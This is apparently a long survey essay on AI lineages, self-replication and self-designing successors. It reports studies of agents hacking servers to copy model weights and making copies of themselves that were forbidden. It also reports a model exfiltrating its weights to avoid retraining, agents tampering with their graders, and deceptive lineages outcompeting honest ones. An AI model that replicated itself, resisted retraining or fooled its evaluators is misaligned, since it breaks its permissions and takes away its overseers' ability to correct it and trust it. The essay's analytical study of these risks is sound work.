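Suppose the raw error rate is 10 per 100 billion bits, slightly above the threshold. Each attempt to copy the one-gigabyte file then succeeds 45% of the time, so the computer needs about 2.2 attempts for each good copy. At ten times that error rate, it would need about 3,000 attempts. But if it splits the file into 8,000 blocks with a checksum for each, only about one block in 1,000 fails, and copying the failed blocks again adds about 0.1% to the work.

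Hintze's point about perfect copiers applies here too. The checks that protect a lineage from decay remove the accidental variation it could have used to adapt, so any improvement has to come from deliberate changes.

Checksums are less help to a machine that has to build its own hardware. In 2015 the biologist Axel Kowald applied the error threshold to self-replicating space probes, which would travel to another star system, build copies of themselves from local materials and send those on. He proposed that copying errors could build up over generations and that this could explain why nobody has found such a probe in our solar system. A probe could protect its blueprint with checksums, but a worn tool may make a slightly worse tool even from a perfect blueprint. The probe would have to measure its products accurately, using instruments that earlier probes had also built. Files don't have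 this problem as long as somebody else supplies working computers.

### Keeping a goal for millions of years

A goal written in a file could perhaps last as long as the file itself, which may be almost indefinitely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that AGI would make this possible. Detailed values could be stored digitally, with error correction to keep the record accurate and copies in many places to protect it from local disasters. Institutions run by AGI could then pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by an intelligent being would interrupt them.

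The claim about storage holds up well. Suppose each bit of a one-gigabyte file has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each year, and the owner keeps several copies, compares them once a year and corrects each bit by majority vote. An error survives only if the same bit flips in most of the copies in the same year.

| Copies | Average time until an error survives |
|---|---|
| 3 | 42 years |
| 5 | 12.5 million years |
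| 7 | 3.6 trillion years |

These figures assume that the copies fail independently and that somebody or something maintains them throughout. No fixed number of copies lasts forever, but adding two more makes them last far longer.

Preserving the file is much easier than preserving what a system does with it. *The Control Problem*, a forum discussion, includes the objection that people expect too much of error-correcting codes. A code can guarantee that the bits are right, but not that a system built from them will have the intended effect on a changing world. A goal such as "protect human welfare" may need interpreting in situations its writers never imagined, and two systems with identical copies of the goal might interpret it differently.

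How long a lineage can keep the same goals depends largely on how its systems store them. If goals were in a separate file, a system could learn new things without changing them. In today's language models, the same weights hold knowledge and dispositions, so training that adds knowledge can also change behaviour. An institution could avoid this by regularly restarting its AI from the original weights and asking it to settle disputes about what the goal means. The restarted AI would never drift, but it would know only what others told it about the world since its training.

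Finnveden and colleagues argue that lasting goals are feasible, but they don't claim that anyone will choose them or that they would be good. Their argument is strongest for an institution that never needs to redesign the AI at its centre. An institution with rivals or new problems will probably want better systems, and a checksum can't help preserve the goals in those systems because their weights are supposed to be different.

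### Trusting a redesigned successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied how an agent that relies on mathematical proof can know that a more capable successor will keep its goals. They call an agent *tiling* if it will approve building a very similar agent with similar goals, so that the pattern can repeat like tiles on a floor.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms *T*, that the action serves its goal. It designs a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The agent can't check every future action in advance, since the successor will face situations the agent can't foresee. It has to reason in general terms:

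1. The successor will act only if it can prove from *T* that the action is good.
2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will be good.

The agent can't justify the middle step. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that if *T* proves "if *T* proves X, then X is true", then *T* proves X itself. If *T* could prove that conditional for every statement, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. Consistent axioms therefore can't be used to prove that everything they prove is true, so the agent can't approve a successor that reasons with the same axioms, a problem called the *Löbian obstacle*.

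An agent could have an extra axiom stating that *T* is reliable and build a successor that uses only *T*. But that successor would then have to build something weaker still. An agent with 100 layers of such axioms could approve a chain of 100 successors, each one layer weaker than the last, before the layers ran out. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical workarounds, but these solved the problem only partly, especially for agents that reason with probabilities.

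Requiring a safety proof with every change doesn't avoid the difficulty, because a safety proof for a successor that acts on its own proofs has to show that those proofs can be trusted. Löb's theorem doesn't apply to some weaker logical systems, but they can express or prove less.

A more basic objection is that real AI systems don't work this way. In a comment on the announcement of *Tiling Agents*, a machine-learning researcher doubts that self-modification should be a separate subject, since almost any learning changes the learner. Developers also deploy new models after testing them, without proving anything about how they will behave. The Löbian obstacle therefore limits how certain an agent of this kind can be about its successors, but it doesn't prevent successors from being built.

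Testing gives weaker assurance, and even a small chance of failure at each redesign adds up over a long lineage. If each redesign has a 99% chance of preserving a goal, independently of the others, the goal has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 redesigns. For the goal to have a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 redesigns, each redesign would need about a 99.99% chance of preserving it.

Developers can prevent some of this drift by comparing each new version with the original instead of its predecessor. Suppose a company accepts a new version if it answers no more than 1% of a set of ethical questions differently from the version before. After 50 replacements, up to half the answers could have changed even though every version passed. Applying the same limit to differences from the original would keep the total change to 1% or less. This is a practical reason to keep the original's weights,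 or at least a record of its answers.

The comparison covers only the questions in the set, and a mistake in the original answers would last as long as the test does. In Lo and Zhao's model, agents that judge their own improvements by the wrong target reach the wrong behaviour sooner when they search more, while their measured performance keeps rising. A company that wants a lineage to keep its goals but not its mistakes therefore needs someone outside the lineage to re-examine the test from time to time.

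## Self-replication and competition for computing resources

An AI system *self-replicates* when it produces a working copy of itself that can do the same in turn. Besides the model's weights, a working copy needs software to load them, chips with enough fast memory, electricity, and either money to pay for all this or access to someone else's machines. A self-replicating AI has to obtain these things without human help.

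### What limits the number of copies

When anyone can download a model's weights, hardware usually limits how many copies can run. Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, so a ten-terabyte disk could hold 84 copies, but running them all separately would take 168 high-end chips, two for each copy. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for two such chips at $5 to $8 an hour. At $6 an hour, $10,000 a month would keep two copies running around the clock. The same money would run nine copies of a smaller model that needs only one older chip at $1.50 an hour.

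Keeping a model's weights private also limits self-replication. An agent using the model may be able to start more instances through the company's service, but the company can stop them all by closing the account. To run independently, the agent would have to steal the weights and find enough hardware to run them, which may require many chips.

### Copies made on request

In most experiments, researchers tell an agent to copy itself and measure how often it succeeds. In 2024 Pan and colleagues reported that agents with access to the computer they ran on could copy their own weights and start a second instance. Air and colleagues reported that in a 2025 follow-up, an agent using the open model Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70% of attempts, but the experimenters had given it access to the machine that would host the copy.

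The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, divided self-replication into 20 groups of tasks in its 2025 benchmark RepliBench. The tasks cover obtaining resources, getting weights out of a company's systems, installing them elsewhere and keeping the copy running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the groups. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model with a 7% chance of success per attempt would score about 52% (1 − 0.93¹⁰). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models did well at obtaining computing power and less consistently at the other tasks. RepliBench did not test whether a model could carry out all the steps in sequence.

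*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on five small tasks, such as duplicating the agent's program, leaving a process running in the background, and placing a copy in a neighbouring container (a sealed-off section of a computer). Each model tried each task once, and 26 of the 40 attempts succeeded. The benchmark's overall score is a poor guide to ability because it also rewards speed and low use of resources. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks and got the lowest score, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and tied for the highest. The agents copied their own program but not the underlying model's weights, so their copies would still depend on whoever ran the model.

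Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence in May 2026. They told an agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable web server, copy a model's weights and the agent's software onto it, and start the copy. An attempt succeeded if the copy answered requests. The table shows some of the models they tested.

| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Refusals | Working copies in the other attempts |
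|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

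The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen's. Their results show that such agents are quickly getting better at installing a model on a hacked machine, but only the Qwen agents replicated themselves. The percentages are also imprecise, since 16 successes in 48 attempts are compatible with a true rate between 22% and 47%. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's success rate drops to 15% and Qwen3.5-122B's to 7%.

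For the older models, copying the weights was harder than breaking into the server. Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 attempts but transferred the weights in only eight and produced a working copy in two.

The copies could also reproduce. In one successful run, Qwen3.6-27B started from a single instruction and spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The experimenters stopped it after three copies. In a separate series, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of attempts as the original, 9% as a copy and 6% as a copy of a copy, each time against a different target. If these rates multiply, about one attempt in a thousand would complete all three steps.

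The experimenters made the task easier than it would be outside a test. They gave each target one simple flaw, suitable chips and no defences such as intrusion detection, and they told the agent which machine to attack. Few servers on the internet have such chips, and Air and colleagues think that finding ones an agent can both reach and break into is probably the main real-world obstacle.

### Copies that nobody asked for

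A system that can copy itself when told to may never do so otherwise. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, gave agents tasks in which extra copies were useful but did not tell them to replicate. In one task, the agent had to keep the response time of an overloaded online service below 50 milliseconds, which it could do by starting more copies of itself on a cluster of computers.

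Each model had ten attempts. Claude Sonnet 4 solved the problem every time, averaging two new copies and never making more than it needed. Qwen2.5-72B also solved it every time but made too many copies in every attempt, averaging 6.6. Qwen3-32B made too many in eight attempts when it reasoned step by step first and in all ten when it didn't, but that difference is too small to mean much on its own.

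Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the 21 models they tested showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. That is a strong description of results that show wasteful copying rather than an attempt to escape. The agents used the cluster's ordinary controls, some copying was the right solution, and the owner could have removed the extra copies with the same controls.

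In a variation on the task with more worrying results, the experimenters forbade the agents to use the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then made no copies, and o4-mini made them in 20% of attempts, down from 90%. But Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in every attempt, and Qwen3-32B did so in 90%. The prohibition conflicted with the job of fixing the service, so these agents may have put the job first.

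Models have also tried to move their weights out of a company's control. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus did this in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition, after it was trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even as the models' measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Models seem to make such attempts only under particular conditions, which experimenters usually create on purpose.

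### Survival outside a test

No experiment described so far shows an AI system sustaining itself outside a test. To do that, a system would have to find machines that nobody had prepared for it, avoid detection, and replace its copies as people shut them down. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, but Air and colleagues note that no weights were transferred.

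Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They assessed two studies, Pan and colleagues' follow-up and RepliBench, and judged that one supported the ability and the other counted against it. Neither study tested a system against a realistic series of obstacles. The review covers studies found up to August 2025, so it omits the later experiment in which copies made further copies. That experiment weakens the case against the basic ability but doesn't settle whether copies would survive.

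Whether a population of copies survives depends on how quickly people remove copies compared with how quickly new ones appear. Suppose each copy makes one attempt an hour and succeeds 6% of the time. It produces a new copy about every 17 hours on average, so the population shrinks if people remove copies sooner than that. If a copy lasts ten days, the median time that companies took to detect an intruder in a 2024 report, it produces about 14 others. This assumes an endless supply of vulnerable machines with suitable chips, but the real supply is limited. Large file transfers and heavy chip use could also reveal a copy much sooner.

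### Agents that pay their own way

An AI system could avoid having to break into machines by earning money and renting them. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe a system that would sustain itself this way without continuing human involvement. They expect it to develop through four levels:

1. A person supplies the agent's accounts and computers.
2. The agent earns enough to cover its costs but still depends on one host.
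3. It rents more machines and starts copies of itself, so its lineage can survive the loss of a host.
4. It also revises its own methods as markets and rules change.

The agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue is at least as high as its costs:

E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(servers) + C(payment fees) + C(failed attempts)

Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. If it rented one chip at $1.50 an hour, it would pay $252 a week and lose at least $52. At $1 an hour, it would have $32 left for all its other costs. The $200 figure comes from a LinkedIn post by the person who built the agent, so it is weak evidence that such a business works even for a week.

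Other evidence suggests that agents would struggle to earn a steady income. Qu and colleagues cite results from the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, in which a leading agent successfully completed only 2.5% of the work. Some agents hold cryptocurrency and spend it themselves, but most depend on a single source of income, typically issuing novelty coins. Qu and colleagues reply that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow line of work or some of the time, and that running costs are falling. Both points are reasonable, but cheaper computing also helps the agent's competitors, who can lower their prices.

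At the third level, the lineage persists if it starts new copies faster than others take them down. Qu and colleagues argue that cloud companies and governments can make self-sovereign agents rarer but can't rule them out, because an agent can spread its copies across companies and countries. But by their own condition, a lineage dies out if takedowns stay faster than new copies, so the authorities don't have to prevent every launch to end one.

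How hard the copies are to stop also depends on the developer's motives. A developer who wants to keep the profits might have all the copies share one account, and emptying that account would hinder the whole lineage. Copies with separate accounts would be much harder to stop, and Qu and colleagues suggest that some people might release such copies as an experiment.

### A hundred replicators on a fixed budget

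When computing power is limited, one lineage can grow only by taking machines from others or finding new ones. Hintze studied this competition with populations of 100 of his tiny language models, which reproduced by writing out their genomes. Every model received the same computing budget *B*. Its own development used up an amount *C*, and each offspring cost *R*, so a working model could produce

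k = (B − C) / R offspring, rounded down

With B = 40, C = 15.6 and R = 1 (in trillions of calculations), the result is 24.4, or 24 offspring. Halving the budget to 20 would reduce that to four, because development would still take 15.6 trillion calculations. A model whose development takes more calculations than its budget allows has no offspring.

The software pooled all the offspring and drew 100 at random for the next generation. Broken models took up places but could not reproduce. About 5.5% of the first model's offspring were exact copies of it, and no more than 12 of the 100 models worked in generations 1 to 3. After 16 generations, the share of exact copies had risen to 92%.

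Two mutations explain most of the improvement. The first widened the network, which raised the development cost to 18.5 and cut the number of offspring from 24 to 21. But 12 of those 21 were exact copies, compared with two of the original 24. Making fewer offspring was a net gain because most of the extra ones had been useless. The second mutation made training faster and more accurate, and 21 of 25 offspring were exact copies. All 88 working models in the last generation descended from a model with both mutations.

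In an earlier run, Hintze selected parents only for using few resources during development. One mutant had damaged the instructions for its own training, so it barely trained and used very few resources. In generation 17, it became the parent for 99 of the 100 places. None of its offspring could replicate, and the population died out in generation 18. An owner who rewards agents for the number of copies they start could make the same mistake.

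These were single runs with tiny models, and a computer fault wiped out the offspring of 39 models in the first generation of the successful run. The budget rule also gave every model an equal share of computing power, so no model could take any from another.

In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) did let programs steal energy. They started with 16,384 programs, each made of 32 random bytes, and paired them up in rounds. Every program received 24 units of energy per round and spent one unit per instruction. It could reproduce by overwriting its partner's code. It could also steal energy, but it lost a fifth of whatever it took.

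An efficient replicator needs about 11 units to copy itself, so two programs that don't steal each gain 13. If only one steals 10 units, it gains 21 and the other gains 3. If both steal, each gains 11. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which stealing is defection.

Stealing stayed rare even though programs were paired at random and could not remember earlier encounters. Theft drained the energy that both programs needed, so thieves often ran too slowly to finish copying themselves. Programs that didn't steal built up energy and could overwrite a thief before it finished its copy. When energy was plentiful in some places and scarce in others, populations with random pairings declined into simpler programs with less energy, while populations whose programs met only their neighbours kept both their energy and their complexity.

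The result depends on theft being wasteful and on a program's speed being tied to its share of the energy. An AI agent that takes over a rented machine wastes little of the machine's computing power, so this restraint may not carry over to it. The programs in the simulation also cooperated only by not stealing energy, and they still reproduced by overwriting one another.

### What cheap copying does to earnings

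In *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson considers what would happen if workers could copy themselves. His workers are emulations, human minds scanned from brains and run on computers. He argues that cheap copying would drive their earnings down to the cost of running them.

Suppose a copy costs $2 an hour to run, and an hour of its work earns $50 minus 4 cents for every copy already in the market.

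| Copies at work | Earnings per hour | Left after running costs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $46 | $44 |
| 600 | $26 | $24 |
| 875 | $15 | $13 |
| 1,200 | $2 | $0 |

As long as a copy earns more than $2 an hour, somebody can profit by making another, so the number rises to 1,200. A human who needs $15 an hour for the same work can't compete once there are more than 875 copies. If running costs then fall to $1 an hour, owners will add 25 copies and each copy's earnings will also fall to $1.

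The example assumes free copying, no limit on the number of copies, many competing owners, and as many machines as anyone wants at the same price. A single owner with no competitors would stop at 600 copies, where total profit is highest. If only 500 machines existed, competition for them would raise the cost of running a copy to $30 an hour, which is also what each copy would earn. Hanson's conclusion would still hold, but the owners of the machines would collect the extra $28. Demand could also grow as the work got cheaper, which would support more copies but would not raise their earnings for long.

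Hanson also expects people to make many copies for short tasks and then end them. If a job can be split into 20 independent one-hour tasks, one copy takes 20 hours and costs $40, while 20 copies finish in one hour for the same price. Air and colleagues' Qwen agents already worked somewhat like this, since the agent that broke into a server started a second one to install the model. Hanson writes that a short-lived copy may see its end as more like forgetting an afternoon than dying. That view is easier to accept if the copy's results survive and the original carries on, but harder if the copy has run long enough to develop its own plans.

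The economist Bryan Caplan objected that owners would copy the most docile minds and keep them as slaves. That would change who received the money but not the number of copies, since competing owners would still add copies until the last one barely covered its costs. Caplan's scenario fits today's AI systems better than Hanson's, in which the copies are paid workers, because companies receive everything their models earn.

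In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom raised the deeper worry that competition might favour minds that never rest or enjoy anything, if they do the same work more cheaply. Hanson thinks that copies with low earnings could still have lives worth living, but his argument assumes they would remain much like people. The example doesn't require them to, since owners would copy whichever kind of mind cost the least to run.

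### Limits on reproduction

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that digital minds could quickly outnumber humans and that competition could push wages below what people need to live on. If anyone could make copies and every new mind had a claim to public support, no budget would be large enough. A society that promised support to every mind would therefore have to limit reproduction in some way. If every copy could also vote, whoever could afford the most copies could win an election.

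A cap on the number of copies would keep earnings up. With at most 500 copies in the example, each would earn $30 an hour, or $28 after running costs. But an illegal copy would clear the same $28, so a stricter cap would give people more reason to break it.

Another option is to require anyone who makes a copy to pay for its upkeep in advance. At $2 an hour, a copy costs $17,520 a year, and a fund earning 3% above inflation would need $584,000 to cover that indefinitely. Few people would pay that much for a copy that works for an hour, so the rule would have to exempt short-lived copies or people would stop making them. Copies could also share one vote and one claim to support, which would remove the incentive to make copies to gain votes or support, but not the commercial incentive.

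Any of these limits could fail if a single group ignored it. A lineage that doubles every month grows from one copy to more than 1,000 in ten months, while lineages that obey the limit stay the same size. Bostrom's answer is a *singleton*, a single top-level authority that could enforce the limits everywhere. It would need enough power to be dangerous itself, and it would be hard to remove if it went wrong.

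A less drastic approach is to control the hardware that copies run on. Copy counters inside the systems can fail or disappear, but every running copy of a large model occupies chips that somebody owns. Owners of large data centres could require a permit for each copy and check what their customers run. This would work best for models that need many chips and badly for models like Qwen3.6-27B, which can run on a single chip and may soon run on a home computer.

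## Which lineages spread when AI systems design their successors

Whoever allocates chips to copies also influences what later AI systems will be like. Once AI systems design their own successors, the systems already running produce the designs, and people only choose which ones to run. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, works out which lineages would spread under this arrangement. His results are theorems about a simplified model, not experimental findings.

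### A tree of possible designs

Biologists start from a theorem that Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Without mutation, a population's average fitness never falls, and in each generation it rises by the variance in fitness divided by the average. Suppose half a population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 3. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the next generation's average is 2.5.

When offspring can mutate, the type with the highest fitness doesn't always win. A type with fitness 3 grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation if 60% of its offspring have fatal mutations. A type with fitness 2 grows by a factor of 1.8 if 10% do, so it outgrows the first type despite its lower fitness. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

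DNA mutations are also small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an AI system might design a successor almost nothing like itself. Harris therefore replaces the biologists' model with an endless tree. The tree starts from one program, and each program branches to the successors it might design. The number of programs that fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits, so he assumes that no lineage ever returns to an earlier design.

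Let Q(n, m) be the probability that program *m* designs program *n*, and let f(m) be the fitness of *m*, which here means the computing resources that people allot to its successors. If y(m, t) is the amount of *m* running in generation *t*, then

y(n, t+1) = Σ Q(n, m) · f(m) · y(m, t)

where the sum runs over every program *m*. For example, one unit of a program with fitness 1.5 that designs A with probability 80% and B with probability 20% leads to 1.2 units of A and 0.3 of B. People control *f* but not *Q*. They can refuse to run a design, but they can't decide what a program will propose.

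### Growth over many generations

A program's own fitness is a poor guide to how its lineage will do later, since a successful program may design useless successors. Harris measures long-run success with the *lineage exponent*. If one unit of a program has grown into a lineage of size Z(s) after *s* generations, the exponent is

g = the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as *s* grows

A lineage's long-run average growth factor per generation is the geometric mean of its growth factors in each generation. Within a generation, the growth factor is the ordinary average of the members' fitness, so a lineage with half its members at fitness 2 and half at 0.5 grows by a factor of 1.25. Growth factors multiply across generations, so if every member has fitness 2 in one generation and 0.5 in the next, the lineage returns to its original size and its average growth factor is 1.

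When two lineages compete, the one with the higher exponent eventually takes over, however rare it is at first. Suppose one lineage grows by 10% per generation and starts at 1% of the population, while the rest grows by 5%. The ratio between them starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048, in each generation. The two draw level when

1.048^t = 99, which gives t ≈ 99 generations

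The faster lineage makes up only 2.5% of the population after 20 generations but 99% after 198, so somebody watching its share early on would have little warning that it would take over.

One lineage can displace another even when their exponents are equal. A lineage whose fitness is 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on has an exponent of 1, the same as a lineage whose fitness is always 1. But after 99 generations the first lineage has shrunk to a hundredth of its original size, and its share approaches zero. Some lineages have no exponent, because they alternate between fast and slow growth over longer and longer periods.

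The exponent can fall from ancestor to descendant but can't rise. A descendant's lineage is part of its ancestor's, so if the descendant's lineage grows by 10% per generation forever, the ancestor's must grow at least that fast in the long run. This holds even if the descendant began as a thousandth of the ancestor's lineage, because the starting size has less and less effect on the average growth rate as generations pass. The ancestor's exponent therefore already reflects the best that any of its descendants will achieve. A descendant's exponent can be lower, for example if it leads only to dead ends.

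Harris illustrates this with a tree in which every program has two possible successors, one better and one worse, each with a probability of 50%. The first program has fitness 1. Its successors' fitness differs from its own by 1/2, and this difference halves with each generation. Each program's exponent is the highest fitness that its descendants can approach.

| Program | Its own fitness | Lineage exponent |
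|---|---|---|
| First program | 1 | 2 |
| Better successor | 1.5 | 2 |
| Worse successor | 0.5 | 1 |
| Better, then better | 1.75 | 2 |
| Better, then worse | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Worse, then better | 0.75 | 1 |
| Worse, then worse | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The program reached by a better step and then a worse one is fitter than the first program, but its lineage has poorer prospects. Selection acts quickly, and the descendants of the better first successor grow from 50% of the population in the first generation to 75% in the second and 90% in the third.

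Any single worse step permanently lowers the exponent below 2, so the lineage it starts eventually dies out. Most programs running at any given time still have a worse step somewhere in their ancestry, because half of all new designs are the worse one. Those steps are mostly recent, and selection hasn't yet removed the lineages they started.

### Judging agents by their descendants

Nobody can measure a lineage exponent directly, since that would take infinitely many generations. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) uses a practical substitute to decide which coding agents should produce more descendants. A coding agent is a program that lets a language model read files, run tests and edit code. Here, the agent produces a child by editing its own program, while the model's weights stay fixed.

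The method is named after the biologist Julian Huxley and Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Huxley wrote about clades, groups made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. The Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely practical, so earlier systems relied on test scores. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a search that keeps every agent in an archive and always gives each one some chance of selection, but favours agents that score well themselves.

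The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent produces the next child by adding up the test results of each agent and all its descendants. Suppose Agent A passes 12 of 20 tests but its descendants pass only 20 of 60, while Agent B passes 9 of 20 and its descendants pass 36 of 60. A's own score is higher, but B's lineage passes 56% of its tests and A's only 40%, so B is more likely to be chosen. The choice is partly random, which gives agents with few results a chance. The search also tests agents on one task at a time, so it can stop spending effort on a child that keeps failing.

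Wang and colleagues compared this method with two earlier ones, the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA. Each method started from the same agent and could run up to 800 tests. The tests came from either 60 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, or Polyglot, a set of programming exercises. The correlations are between each method's measure of an agent and the best score among that agent's descendants.

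| | SICA | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, SWE-bench tasks | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Correlation, Polyglot | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Final accuracy, SWE-bench tasks (40.0% at start) | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Final accuracy, Polyglot (20.3% at start) | 25.4% | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| Processor hours, SWE-bench tasks | Did not finish | 1,231 | 517 |
| Processor hours, Polyglot | 572 | 2,385 | 347 |

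The correlations are the most useful result, because they show that an agent's own score only weakly predicts its descendants' success. The differences in accuracy are less convincing, since 56.7% and 53.3% of 60 tasks differ by only two tasks. The saving in processor time is large, but some of it comes from running tests and producing children in parallel.

In a longer search, with 8,000 tests drawn from all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried the resulting agent on 207 tasks from a related collection that was not used in the search. It solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for the original agent and 39.6% for a leading agent designed by people, using the same language model. The new agent solved only one more task than the human-designed one, so the two are about equal. All these benchmarks consist of short programming tasks,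 and it is unknown whether a lineage's results would predict its success as well on more varied work.

Later systems let more of the process evolve. In *Hyperagents* (2026), agents can also change the procedure that generates their modifications, which the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps fixed. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer agent evolves alongside the coding agents and helps evaluate them. People still choose the final benchmark, but the reviewer agent does part of the judging that Harris's model leaves to people.

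### Whether the best design survives

Fitness does not always rise in Harris's model. If every program can design only one successor, and each successor is worse than the last, fitness falls towards zero because there are no alternatives to select from. A temporary fall can be useful, since a less fit design may be a necessary step towards a much better one.

Harris therefore looks for conditions that prevent a lasting decline. One is that every program has at least a minimum probability, η, of designing a successor as fit as itself. This keeps the population's long-run growth factor at or above η times the highest reachable fitness. The guarantee is weak, because if η is 5% and the highest fitness is 2, the floor is only 0.1, and average fitness can keep rising and falling forever.

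A stronger condition, *η-locking*, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only locked copies. If fitness also has an upper bound, average fitness converges to the highest reachable value, and almost the whole population ends up near that value.

Locked copies of the best design eventually outnumber everything else because they keep all their offspring, while other programs lose some. Suppose the highest fitness is 2 and η is 5%. An unlocked lineage loses at least 5% of its successors to locked copies in each generation, so its unlocked population grows by a factor of at most 1.9, while the population of locked copies of the best design doubles.

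The population therefore reaches its highest fitness by becoming almost entirely locked, and locked copies design nothing new. In the model, even a tiny unlocked share can keep producing new designs, but a real population is finite and can run out of unlocked systems. Among 1,000 equally fit systems with a 5% chance of locking per generation, fewer than one unlocked system would remain on average after 135 generations. If no system had found the best design by then, the search would probably never reach it.

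Whether fitness has an upper bound also matters. Suppose 5% of each new design's successors are locked copies, 1% are a far better design and 94% are useless. If each improvement is so large that the new design's successors outnumber all other systems, about 94% of the population can be useless in every generation, even as average fitness rises without limit.

Harris doesn't discuss a cap on unchanged copies, but his definitions suggest that one would prevent permanent locking. If each design could be copied unchanged for only 20 generations, as with the copy counters described earlier, the locking condition would fail and the theorem would no longer guarantee that fitness reaches its maximum. Fitness could still rise without any copying, as it does in Harris's tree of better and worse successors. But if a design has fitness 2 and every altered version has fitness 0.5, the cap would make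 a lineage that doubles in each generation start halving after the twentieth.

The effect depends on how the rule defines a copy. The theorem requires successors to have the same fitness, but not the same code, so a lineage could satisfy a ban on exact copies by changing a comment that the computer ignores. A stricter rule would have to cover designs that behave alike, which is much harder to check. A limit on how many copies run at once would be less harmful than a limit on generations, because the best design could survive without filling the population. Its growth would then depend on how many copies were already running, and Harris's model doesn't allow for that.

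### When fitness and usefulness differ

High fitness doesn't guarantee that a system is useful to people. Harris proves that under locking and bounded fitness, average usefulness settles at the level that goes with the highest fitness, provided that average usefulness stays within limits and changes smoothly with fitness. That level may be good or bad. The result also fails if one bad system can cause a catastrophe. If one system in a million is dangerous, a population of a million still contains one dangerous system on average.

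Harris then considers evaluators whom AI systems can fool. He assumes that fitness is the sum of contributions from real ability and from deception, and that the two evolve independently. Under locking and bounded fitness, both rise to their highest reachable values. Suppose an honest system with the greatest possible ability has fitness 1.0, and an equally able system that also fools its evaluators has fitness 1.1. If the deceptive lineage starts at 1% of the population, it matches the honest lineage in size after about 48 generations. If deception adds only 0.01, the deceptive lineage still catches up, but it takes about 460 generations.

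The assumption that deceptiveness and ability are independent matters because selection would favour the honest system if becoming more deceptive made a system less able and the loss outweighed the gain. Harris also leaves out communication between AI systems, responses to what people do, and the merging of two designs. Merging could let developers combine one lineage's ability with another's honesty.

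He suggests allocating resources according to automated tests, which would remove the advantage of deceiving people, but he accepts that systems could still exploit flaws in the tests. Lo and Zhao cite an OpenAI evaluation from 2026 in which roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the software that graded them. Automated tests may therefore favor systems that are good at deceiving software instead of people. That would be an improvement only if the software is harder to fool than people are, or if people can repair it faster than the agents find new flaws.

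### Who chooses what gets copied

Harris's model assumes that people control the resources for reproduction, but others have argued about whether people will keep that control and whether it is enough. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition among developers can favour AI systems that preserve themselves and acquire resources. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that this depends on the kind of selection. They consider today's systems domesticated, but agree that superintelligent systems could be gravely dangerous if they went feral, meaning that they reproduced and competed without human supervision.

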